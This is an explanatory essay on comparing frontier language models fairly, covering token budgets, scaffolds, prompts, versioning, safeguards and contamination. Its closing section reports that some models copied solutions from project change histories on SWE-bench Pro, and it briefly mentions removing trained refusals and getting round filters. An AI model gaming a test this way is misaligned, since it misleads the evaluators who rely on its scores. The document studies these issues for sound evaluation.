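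Suppose a model writes 50,000 tokens while fixing a software problem. It reads 200,000 tokens of unique text, and its total input, counting rereading, is 5 million tokens. Its weighted total is 50,000 + 46,000 + 100,000 = 196,000 tokens. CAISI's limit for SWE-bench Verified is 500,000, so this model has 304,000 left. Another model that reads the same amount but writes 300,000 tokens reaches 446,000 and has only 54,000 left.

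The cap therefore puts models that reason at length at a disadvantage. In the evaluation of V4 Pro, CAISI ran the models at their highest reasoning settings, which tend to produce the most text. Models that work in many small steps also use up the budget quickly, because they reread the conversation at each step. If the conversation grows by 1,000 tokens per step, a model takes in about 5 million tokens over 100 steps, which count as 101,000 towards the budget. Over 200 steps it takes in about 20 million, which count as 402,000, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the amount of rereading. Companies also divide text into tokens in different ways, so the same file can use more of one model's budget than of another's.

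Other evaluators' limits are hard to compare with CAISI's. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens of output and new input, plus 20 million tokens of stored input. The model that wrote 300,000 tokens would use about a quarter of each limit, compared with 89% of CAISI's budget. Epoch AI has seen models reach its limits only in unusual cases, such as when a model gets stuck in a loop. CAISI doesn't report how many of GLM-5.2's attempts ended at the limit, so readers can't tell how much the budget lowered its score of 75.3% on the same benchmark. CAISI does warn that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', and it gives the token budget as one likely reason.

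For ExploitBench, CAISI limits the number of messages to 300 instead. This limit favours models that do a lot in each message, and long reasoning does not count towards it.

A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. UK AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for cyber and software tasks rises with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. About 8% of the tasks in its cyber suite needed a limit of at least 10 million tokens, and no model it tested finished the simulated attack on a corporate network with less than 30 million. These figures count plain tokens. Counted the same way, the run that CAISI would count as 446,000 tokens comes to 5.3 million.

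Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, according to UK AISI. A low token limit is therefore likely to understate a new model's lead over an older reference model, even if both have the same limit. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. There was also no gain to miss on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where every model stopped improving within the usual limit and a higher one would only have raised the cost.

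*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) made a more careful comparison. It tested three generations of OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks, with the same scaffold, the same prompts and five attempts per task under each condition. The token limit ranged from 5 to 30 million depending on the benchmark, but was the same for every model. The reasoning level was "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's, but every model had the same 16,000 reasoning tokens per call.

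McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models over a wide range of budgets. One long run per model can cover the whole range if the evaluator records when the model solved each task, because the score for any smaller budget can be calculated from that run. This method is less reliable when the scaffold displays how many tokens the model has left, as Epoch AI's does, because displaying a smaller budget may change how the model works from the start.

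### One scaffold for all models or the best for each

SWE-bench has a separate leaderboard on which every model works in the same minimal scaffold, with a command line and no other tools. A difference between two models' scores therefore can't come from one having a better scaffold. The comparison can still be unfair, because one model may have been trained to use other tools.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, raise this objection to the setups of both CAISI and Epoch AI. Florian Brand, an AI evaluation researcher who wrote most of the passage, points out that developers train models in richer scaffolds such as Claude Code and OpenCode, which programmers use daily. He argues that testing models in a simple loop with a command line and a fixed budget understates what they can do, and that evaluators should give each model its preferred scaffold and a prompt written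 for it. His example is Bun, a JavaScript tool that was ported from one programming language to another with a million changed lines, although benchmark results made such a port look impossible. This example overstates the problem for PortBench at least, where GPT-5.5 passed 78% of the hidden tests in CAISI's simple scaffold.

Low scores do not distort a comparison if they are too low by the same amount for every model. The best evidence that the amounts differ is a little old. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, give these results for three models in two scaffolds each (in per cent):

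| Model | First scaffold | Second scaffold | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3 | 70.2 (custom) | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o | 23.0 (SWE-Agent) | 33.2 (Agentless) | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33.0 (Epoch AI's setup) | 57.6 (Agentless) | 24.6 |

DeepSeek's model is 29 points behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the first column and 13 points behind in the second. One cause, which Brand and Denain saw in their own runs, is that some models often failed the task because they couldn't call the tools. A buyer who saw only the first column would have badly underestimated the open-weight model.

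The numbers come from different testers, however, and DeepSeek itself reported the 57.6%. Some scaffolds also produce several solutions and select one, which costs more and raises the score. For the later pair of GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, the maximum effects of 11 and 15 points are much closer together. Brand is therefore probably right that a standard scaffold can exaggerate the gap between open and closed models, but nobody has measured by how much for the models of 2026. His co-author, Nathan Lambert, thinks that closed models are further ahead than Brand does. (Brand also objects to the way CAISI combines its benchmarks into one score, which is a separate matter.)

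Epoch AI had argued against tailoring before Brand published his objection. Someone who adjusts a scaffold for each model can easily fit it to the benchmark, and a difference in scores then partly reflects who did more adjusting. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports an extreme case from an experiment on ARC-AGI-3, in which Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in a familiar game with a hand-made scaffold and 0% in an unfamiliar one.

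Evaluators can reduce this danger by adjusting the scaffold on some tasks and measuring performance on others. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes changing the scaffold to give a model its best chance, and reports results on a held-out suite of 69 tasks. But held-out tasks won't reveal the advantage the target model gets if engineers spend two weeks on it and an afternoon on each reference model. Evaluators should at least record the hours spent and the number of versions tried for each model.

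Epoch AI uses a standard scaffold to compare models and a leading product such as Claude Code to find out how much a frontier model can do. In February 2026 it added results from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to those from its standard scaffold. Using both kinds of scaffold is also the best way to compare a target model with its reference, if the budget allows. If the target model leads with both, the scaffold is unlikely to explain the lead. If the order changes, a company should give more weight to the scaffold its staff will use, and a researcher studying progress over several years should give more weight to the standard one, provided it works properly with the older models.

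### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 has become the clearest example of why both kinds of result belong in a report. ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day, with the results for every reasoning level behind them:

| Reasoning level | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
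| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning levels, so the 37.2-point gap between them is not the difference between the harnesses at either level. The second harness also cost less at every level, roughly $17,000 to $23,000 compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the standard one. Changing the reasoning level changes GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by up to 45 points in the standard harness but only about three in the second, so whether more reasoning helps the model a great deal on this benchmark depends on the harness.

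The main reason is that the official harness removes much of the model's earlier work from its context. OpenAI examined the harness in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol was doing badly in it, and found that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. It also deleted the oldest parts of the conversation once the total exceeded 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game repeatedly from its past moves and a few short notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old text instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

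OpenAI argues that comparisons should use these settings because its products use them. That is a good argument for someone who wants to know what a customer gets. ARC Prize gives every company's model the same minimal interface because it wants to compare the models themselves, and it expects a generally intelligent system to manage its own notes. That is also reasonable, but this interface lowers the scores of models trained to rely on retained reasoning more than those of models trained to write good notes.

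Reporting only 62.7% would suggest that customers get a product that does badly on much of the benchmark, when OpenAI's documented features bring it close to a perfect score at lower cost. A report that gives only the 99.9% may lead readers to compare it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, the mismatched comparison that spread through the press. The 99.9% is also a poor measure of Astra's lead, because a score can't go above 100%. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to completing every level with a harness from Nvidia, so several models may reach the top with enough help from software, and the benchmark would then no longer separate them.

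ARC Prize now plans to publish clearly labeled results from both harnesses for new models. Readers still need the reference models' scores in both. Without GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the second harness on the same private games, we can't tell how much of Astra's improvement would remain there. The tripling of Sol's score on the public games is not a substitute, since the private games are different and Sol scored lower on them to begin with.

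### The developer's own prompt

A developer can also help its model with a few lines of text. The 5–10% that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores lost in CAISI's tests without Z.ai's prompt is enough to change the model's position (in per cent, with the second column calculated from CAISI's range):

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 with the prompt | GLM-5.2 without it | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
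| OTIS AIME 2025 | 98.6 | about 89–94 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 | about 86–91 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8 | about 88–93 | 95.7 | 98.7 |

With the prompt, GLM-5.2 is ahead of V4 Pro on two of the three benchmarks. Without it, GLM-5.2 would be behind on all three, at about the level CAISI measured for GPT-5.4 mini.

It is not entirely clear whether the other models had equal help. The scores for V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 match, after rounding, those CAISI published on May 1, six weeks before GLM-5.2 came out. CAISI therefore probably reused its earlier results, and it is very unlikely to have used Z.ai's prompt to get them. It did give V4 Pro the system prompt (the opening instructions to a model) that DeepSeek recommends, but it doesn't say what prompts it gave the US models.

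GPT-5.5's scores are already so high that even the best possible prompt could add nothing on the first benchmark, 3.6 points on the second and 1.3 on the third, which makes little practical difference. V4 Pro could gain up to 4.3 points on SMT 2025, enough to put it ahead of GLM-5.2, so the order of the two Chinese models in mathematics depends on the prompts. Unequal prompting can't have put GLM-5.2 ahead of GPT-5.5, because GLM-5.2 is behind on all three benchmarks.

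It would also help to know why the prompt works. If GLM-5.2 solves more problems with it, the developer's advice brings out real ability. If the model finds the same answers but the scoring software recognises more of them, the lower scores were a measurement error, which may also affect other models' scores. The evaluator can find out by reading the answers that changed from wrong to right. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how UK AISI similarly reads the records of its tests, because a pass rate alone doesn't reveal software bugs or show whether a model would solve more tasks with a better setup.

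A fair rule is to run every model with the prompt its developer recommends, and once more with a common prompt. The extra run costs little on short benchmarks.

### Is it the model on the label?

Matching the test conditions does not make a comparison valid if the evaluator tests a different model from the one named in the report. One name often covers several versions. McFadyen and colleagues used a newer version of Mythos Preview than UK AISI's first evaluation did. The newer version was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks, so a table should list the two versions separately.

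Many APIs offer two kinds of model name. A general name points to whichever version the developer currently prefers, while a dated or numbered name, such as gpt-4-0613, is meant to stay with one version. Evaluators call using the second kind "pinning", and it prevents the developer from replacing the model halfway through a test. A company may still change the software and hardware that run the model, or its filters and default settings, without announcing it.

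To detect unannounced changes to a model, an evaluator can run the same few dozen tasks at the start, middle and end of the work. The tasks should be of medium difficulty, because scores on very easy or very hard ones would hardly change. With each answer, the evaluator should also save the date, the settings and the model name that the API returns. A clear drop in scores or a sudden change in the length of the answers is a reason to stop and ask the company. A small change is harder to interpret, because the same model gives different answers on different days anyway.

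The reasoning level is also part of what identifies a model. After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, TNW reported that OpenAI had changed several scores in its announcement. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench went from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. An evaluator who compares a new product with GPT-5.6 Sol needs to know which score belongs to the version of Sol that customers can buy. ARC Prize's record-keeping is a useful example. It writes a configuration for each model with its name, reasoning level and token limits, and publishes the model's outputs on ARC Prize's public tasks.

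Developers eventually withdraw older models from their APIs, and nobody outside the company can then rerun them. The old scores remain valid for the conditions under which they were measured. To compare them with new scores, an evaluator can run a third, still-available model under both the old and new conditions. If this bridge model scores 60% in the old setup and 68% in the new one, a first estimate is that the retired model would also gain eight points. But in Brand and Denain's examples, changing the scaffold raised scores by anywhere from 8 to 25 points, so one bridge model can be badly misleading. Three or four give an idea of the range, and the evaluator should label the result as an estimate so that readers don't mistake it for a measured score.

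Open-weight models are safer references because an evaluator who keeps a copy of the weights and the software that runs them can repeat the test years later. Including one in every evaluation, even if it isn't the most interesting reference, makes later comparisons much easier.

### Reproducing a known score first

Hosts often quantise open-weight models, which means storing their parameters with fewer bits. This saves memory but can reduce accuracy. CAISI ran a version of GLM-5.2 with 8 bits per parameter instead of 16. That was a sensible choice for describing the model that people use, but a government that wants to know the most that the published weights can do would also need to test the 16-bit version.

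CAISI reproduced two of GLM-5.2's published scores, on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, and had earlier made the same kind of check for V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond. This is one of the easiest precautions an evaluator can take. If the evaluator's score is far below the developer's, something in the testing process is probably wrong, and it is better to find out before spending weeks on expensive tasks.

Most published GPQA Diamond scores are suitable for such a check. Epoch AI compared its own results with the published scores of eight leading models, each from a different developer. The largest difference was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick, and none was statistically significant. The ten-point gap for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an exception.

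A successful check rules out only large errors. GLM-5.2's score on GPQA Diamond is uncertain by about two points either way, so a loss of two or three points from compression could go unnoticed. GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026 also consist of single questions that need no tools. Their scores would not be affected by a fault in how the scaffold passes on tool calls, or by one that appears only in very long conversations, but either fault would ruin the PortBench results. PortBench is private, so it has no published score to reproduce. The evaluator can instead reproduce a result on a public benchmark with many steps, using the developer's scaffold and budget, and then switch to the standard scaffold. If the score falls only after the switch, the model is running properly and the scaffold or the budget accounts for the drop.

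The check can also introduce bias. Epoch AI describes evaluators trying different hosts and settings until they match a known score. That gives the target model careful adjustment that the reference models may never have had. Evaluators who reproduce a score for the target should do the same for each reference model, or at least for the ones that will decide the conclusion. They should also limit the number of attempts, because if they try enough settings they will match almost any score.

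### Safeguards on or off

Filters around a model can stop it from finishing a task, so CAISI had them switched off on the US models for its capability tests. With the filters on, a blocked attempt would count as a failure. A model that could solve 40% of the tasks but was blocked on half of those would score 20%, the same as a weaker model without filters. Refusals that developers had trained into the models remained active in all cases, so the scores may still be a little lower than what the models could do.

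The safeguard tests ran with the filters on, so they measure the public product. One of them counted how many messages a model completed on ten ExploitBench tasks before the model or a filter stopped the work, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

The two kinds of result describe different things for a US model. GPT-5.5's 40.7% on ExploitBench estimates what people can do with the model if they have unfiltered access, as OpenAI's own staff might, or find a way round the filters. An ordinary customer would probably achieve less, but the safeguard test doesn't show how much less, because it counted messages rather than successful exploits. The difference between filtered and unfiltered access hardly matters for school mathematics, since the filters are unlikely to block such questions.

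For GLM-5.2, both kinds of result describe what anyone with suitable hardware can run. CAISI added no filters in either test, and a user who downloads the weights has none unless they add some. Such a user can also remove the refusals Z.ai trained into the model, so the safeguard results show the least help a determined attacker could get from it. They don't necessarily apply to Z.ai's online service, which CAISI did not test and which may have extra filters.

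Comparing GLM-5.2's 21.4% with GPT-5.5's 40.7% is therefore a fair way to measure what the two developers have built. The comparison is misleading about what attackers gain, because anyone with the hardware can run GLM-5.2 as tested, while GPT-5.5 is available to the public only with filters. To compare the public products, an evaluator has to rerun the full set of exploit tasks with GPT-5.5's filters on and report that score in a separate column labelled "as sold".

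## How a model's age affects its scores

Even under identical test conditions, a newer model may outscore an older one partly because its developers could prepare for the test. OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in 2021. Developers who trained models before then couldn't prepare for it. Later developers could train on similar problems and keep whichever data raised the score, and the web data they trained on may also have included the GSM8K questions.

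### Contamination and training on the test task

Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or their answers in a model's training data. Training on the test task means training on material that resembles the benchmark tasks but doesn't include them. A student can do better on an exam by seeing the questions beforehand or by working through similar exercises, but only the exercises help with new questions.

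A score raised by contamination doesn't show how well the model would do on new tasks. Training on tasks like those in the test can also raise a score, and the resulting skill is real but may be limited to that kind of task. If it is, a comparison with an older model that had no such training overstates how much more capable the new model is in general.

Contamination, where a model has trained on a benchmark's content, is hard to rule out. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, summarises the known ways it happens. A model can train on the test data directly. It can also train on paraphrased questions, which filters that search for identical text miss, or on datasets built from the benchmark, which can pass on its content without repeating its wording.

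A thorough check therefore has to look for more than copies. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This check covers only the tasks used to train the agent, not all the data the underlying model was trained on earlier. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that most models have no public figures on the overlap between training and test data, and that outsiders can't measure it because they have no access to the training data.

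Developers can train on the test task without using any test items. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method for selecting the training documents that most resemble benchmark questions. The method scores a sample of documents by their similarity to more than 14,000 benchmark examples, then trains a classifier to predict scores for the rest. Even the top-ranked documents had a similarity of only about 0.5 to the nearest example, where 1 is a perfect match. A search for copied questions would probably not flag this data, even though the method chose it for its similarity to the benchmarks.

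Comparing a benchmark's release date with the end of a model's training data gives a rough check for contamination without access to the training data. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) applied this check to 12 models released between 2020 and March 2023, using 16 classification datasets. They counted how often a model beat a rule that always gives the most common answer. Of the 192 model-dataset pairs, 136 involved a dataset released before the model's training data ended, and 56 involved a later one. Models beat the rule significantly more often on the earlier datasets. Between two versions of GPT-3, performance rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on later ones, which general improvement can't easily explain.

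Li and Flanigan also checked whether newer datasets were simply harder. They removed tasks known to be difficult and found no relation between a dataset's release year and the accuracy of a smaller model trained for each task. Their term "task contamination" covers any training examples for a task, so their results don't separate the effect of leaked test items from that of training on other examples. They also found that a late release date doesn't rule out contamination. Later GPT-3 models did surprisingly well on FOMC, which came out after their training data ended. Its creators had tried it on GPT-3 models before publication, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI used those inputs to update the models.

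### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much of newer models' lead comes from practice on the test tasks. They tested 56 base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants, and split them into older and newer groups at November 2023. Around that time, developers' reports began to mention methods such as adding instructions and answers to the main training data. The two main benchmarks were GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

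Newer models often use more computing power, so a plain comparison would mix up practice and scale. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated each model's training compute from its size and the amount of text it had read, then fitted this equation:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is compute and r is the score from guessing. The constant c marks the amount of compute below which models score no better than guessing, and α is the rate at which accuracy rises with compute above that amount. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. This lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

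They then fine-tuned all 56 models, training each a little further on the same practice data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference was small and not statistically significant. Scores still rose with compute, so the practice hadn't brought every model to the same level.

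The explanation was tested by giving practice only to the older models. They then outscored their untrained versions by slightly more than the newer models' original lead. This gain vanished when both the practiced and untrained versions received further practice.

Changing the format of the questions had a similar effect. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, a model normally gets credit if it rates the correct answer as the most likely continuation of the text. Newer models had no significant lead in this format, but when the same questions were rewritten as multiple choice with lettered options, newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. They also had no significant lead on MMLU when it was given without lettered options. Memorised answers should help in either format, so newer models probably did better on MMLU mainly because they were better at multiple choice.

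The practice did not remove every difference. On five harder benchmarks, newer models also led at equal compute:

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead after practice |
|---|---|
| GPQA (science), MuSR (reasoning) | at most 0.2 points, not significant |
| BBH (reasoning) | 40% smaller, no longer significant |
| MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics) | 33% smaller, still significant |
| MMLU Pro (knowledge, ten options) | 19% smaller, still significant |

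One possible reason is that the practice data didn't match these tests well. Most of the practice questions had four options, while MMLU Pro has ten. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed six wrong options from each MMLU Pro question, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. But newer models may also have a real advantage on harder material that practice can't make up for.

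A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. In a related analysis of GSM8K, the remaining lead was zero with a standard error of 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a true difference of up to about six points in either direction. The result applies only at equal training compute. A newer model trained with ten times the compute can be much more capable, regardless of any practice it had. Newer models can also need less compute to run. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B with similar training compute, at about a ninth of the size.

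The effect on rankings matters more than the average lead to someone comparing particular models. After the practice, the 56 models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved 21. Repeating the experiment with 36 chat models, which are trained as assistants, gave similar results, although the gap before practice was smaller. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures of 7 and 19 points can't be used to correct scores for models released in 2026.

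### Train-before-test and its limits

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) turned the same idea into a general method of comparison. They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks and measured how closely the benchmarks' rankings agreed. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after it. If there are no ties, two benchmarks agreed on the order of 76% of model pairs on average before fine-tuning and 88% after it.

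Rankings after practice therefore better predict how models will do on another task once someone has trained them for it. They are less useful to a company that wants to use a model without training it further, because an unprepared model will do worse for that company. The method also needs training data for every benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues considered only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples. Their largest models had 14 billion parameters.

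The choice of training data can distort the result as well. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one model on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets, and its score on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points. They proposed a method that needs only one example with a known answer. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely:

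1. The model practises on the single example and receives a reward for correct answers, which teaches it what the task looks like.
2. The model then answers the benchmark's own questions many times. The most common answer to each question counts as correct for the purpose of the reward, so the training never uses the real answers.

The correlation between the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.58 to 0.91. In one comparison, a base version of Llama scored 0.6% on the MATH500 benchmark and a version trained for reasoning scored 50.0%. After both went through the procedure, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%. The original scores came from earlier papers, so different test conditions may account for part of the change. Models trained on answers from a stronger DeepSeek model still kept their lead, which suggests that their training had added real ability.

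Wang and Heckel checked for contamination from training on a benchmark's questions by training models on half of MATH500 and testing them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same. When they skipped the practice example on a set of medical cases, majority voting led one model to answer "appendicitis" almost every time, because a unanimous answer always earned the reward. The method is also poorly suited to writing code, because two correct programs can look different. Wang and Heckel haven't tested it on multi-step tool-use tasks, which most comparisons of frontier models now depend on.

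Both methods change the model's parameters, so outsiders can't apply them to closed models unless the developer offers suitable fine-tuning. An evaluator could train DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights are public, but probably not GPT-5.5, and training only one of them would create the bias the methods are meant to remove. With closed models, the evaluator can still ask the same questions in several formats, show every model the same worked examples in the prompt, and use tasks written after every model's training cutoff. If a model's lead changes a lot with the format, familiarity with the test is a likely cause.

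### DeepSeek V4 Pro on familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how hard it can be to find the cause in practice. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The results on CAISI's suite, which led to the estimate of an eight-month lag, were more mixed (in per cent):

| Benchmark | Held out? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
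|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | yes | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | yes | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking) | no | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | no | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | no | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | no | 97 | 92 | 100 |

V4 Pro is 16 or 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on the held-out benchmarks. On the last three, it ranges from five points behind to five points ahead.

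Contamination could produce this pattern, because developers can't easily train on held-out tasks. But V4 Pro is also 14 points behind on CTF-Archive Diamond, which CAISI built from challenges on an existing university platform. Contamination would also need to have helped DeepSeek more than its US rivals, which train on much of the same web, and CAISI's results don't show that it did.

Narrow training is a more plausible explanation. DeepSeek may have trained V4 Pro heavily on the kinds of task that popular benchmarks contain, which would help less with PortBench's unusual format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found something similar among older models. At equal compute, models trained on both English and Chinese text scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 12 points higher on GSM8K than those trained mainly on English, but the difference disappeared once all the models had the same amount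 of training on such tasks. This makes the explanation credible for V4 Pro, but it isn't direct evidence about how DeepSeek trained it.

The benchmarks also test different skills. A company can be strong in mathematics and weak in hacking because it focused on mathematics, in which case both results are accurate. This would explain the gap on CTF-Archive Diamond even if the companies prepared equally for particular tests. This explanation is less convincing for PortBench, since V4 Pro is only five points behind on the other software benchmark.

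CAISI's simple scaffold and fixed token budgets could have lowered V4 Pro's scores on the long tasks. The budgets it published cover PortBench, CTF-Archive Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, so they can't explain the 17-point gap on ARC-AGI-2.

Narrow training and a different mix of skills together fit the results best, but these scores can't show how much each contributed. An evaluator could test the possible explanations with a few more runs. One run could use fresh questions in the style of GPQA Diamond, and if V4 Pro's score fell while Opus 4.6's did not, that would reveal contamination. To test for narrow training, the evaluator could present familiar software problems in an unfamiliar format. Rerunning PortBench with a richer scaffold and a larger budget for every model would show how the setup affects the scores.

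PortBench is private, so outsiders can't check the most important result. They can't look for faulty tasks or see whether the selection favours American models, and CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the answer. CAISI replies that it committed to its suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks based on results. This answers the charge that it picked the tests V4 Pro failed, but it doesn't show that the suite was balanced to begin with, and readers have only CAISI's word for the commitment.

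ARC-AGI-2 gives some independent support, because it shows almost the same gap to Opus 4.6 and its developer, the ARC Prize Foundation, has no part in CAISI's work on PortBench. The detailed description of PortBench that CAISI plans to publish will help. CAISI could also let an outside group inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement, and it could publish old tasks once it has replaced them.

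Repeated testing can also expose a held-out test to some developers more than others. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented hardware, so DeepSeek never received the tasks. To test a closed model, evaluators usually have to send the tasks to the developer's servers. Contracts may forbid the developer to train on the tasks, but after several rounds of testing, the US developers will have had more opportunity to see PortBench than DeepSeek has.

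### Tests that put older models at a disadvantage

Some benchmarks give older models low scores by design. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions published in early 2025, tested each proposed question on leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept the ones they failed. This is a sensible way to leave room for progress, but it makes the models used as a filter look worse than they are.

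Suppose an old and a new model are equally good, and each can answer 500 of 1,000 questions. If the test's makers keep only the 500 questions the old model got wrong, the old model will score close to 0% on the finished test. The new model would score about 50% if its mistakes were unrelated to the old model's. Models tend to fail on many of the same questions, so the new model's false lead would be smaller, but nobody can calculate its size from the finished test alone.

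Models used as a filter are therefore poor reference models on that benchmark, and so are their close relatives, which are likely to make similar mistakes. A better reference is a model released later, or one from a developer whose models were not used as filters. To measure the gain since GPT-4o, an evaluator needs a test whose questions were not selected because GPT-4o failed them.

Older models can also lack something the task requires. The standard version of GPT-4 launched in 2023 with a context window of about 8,000 tokens, so it couldn't take in a 60,000-token document at once. Early models also had no training in calling tools. A zero on such a task matters to a customer who needs the work done, but it doesn't measure how well the old model reasons. The evaluator should record these tasks separately as impossible for the model, and also compare the two models on the tasks both can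 attempt.

### What faulty tasks do to a comparison

Filtering questions against a model also raises the share of questions with errors in the answer key. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer in the key. A model that can answer 90% of the questions gets 98 of the 980 sound ones wrong, and it is marked wrong on the 20 faulty ones because its correct answers don't match the key. If the makers keep only these 118 questions, the share of faulty questions rises from 2% to 17%.

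Something similar happens when models improve and only the hardest tasks still distinguish them. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by reviewing and selecting its 500 problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated". According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that 59.4% were flawed. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular function names that the task description didn't mention, and in 18.8% they checked for unrelated features.

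These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked problems that were likely to be faulty. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16% of all 500 were faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 would score about 84%. The blog Useful Machines reports that the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Faults in the benchmark may explain part of this apparent slowdown, because few of the problems still unsolved were sound.

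Contamination makes faulty tasks more harmful. If a test requires a function name that the task doesn't mention, a model is unlikely to guess it, but can supply it if it has seen the original fix. The audit found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini could reproduce exact fixes from the benchmark.

Faulty tasks can hide or exaggerate progress between models. In a hypothetical benchmark, 30% of the tasks are faulty, an old model solves 60% of the sound tasks, and a new model solves 90%. If neither passes any faulty tasks, they score 42% and 63%, a gap of 21 points instead of the true 30. If the new model has seen the fixes and passes half of the faulty tasks, its score rises to 78% and the gap grows to 36 points.

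OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Models that had scored around 70% on SWE-bench Verified scored about 23% on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, but most of that drop could come from harder problems as easily as from contamination. A few months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, and that some tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading because they came from real software projects.

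OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so an audit by a neutral group would carry more weight. However, OpenAI was criticising one benchmark it had created and another it had recommended. An evaluator who still wants to use either benchmark should remove the known faulty tasks for every model and recalculate the old scores. Recalculating requires the older model's result on each task, which is a good reason to keep those results as well as the total.

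### Cheating and recognising a test

Newer models also behave differently during tests. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. An older model may not look there, so the loophole can raise a newer model's score without affecting the older model's.

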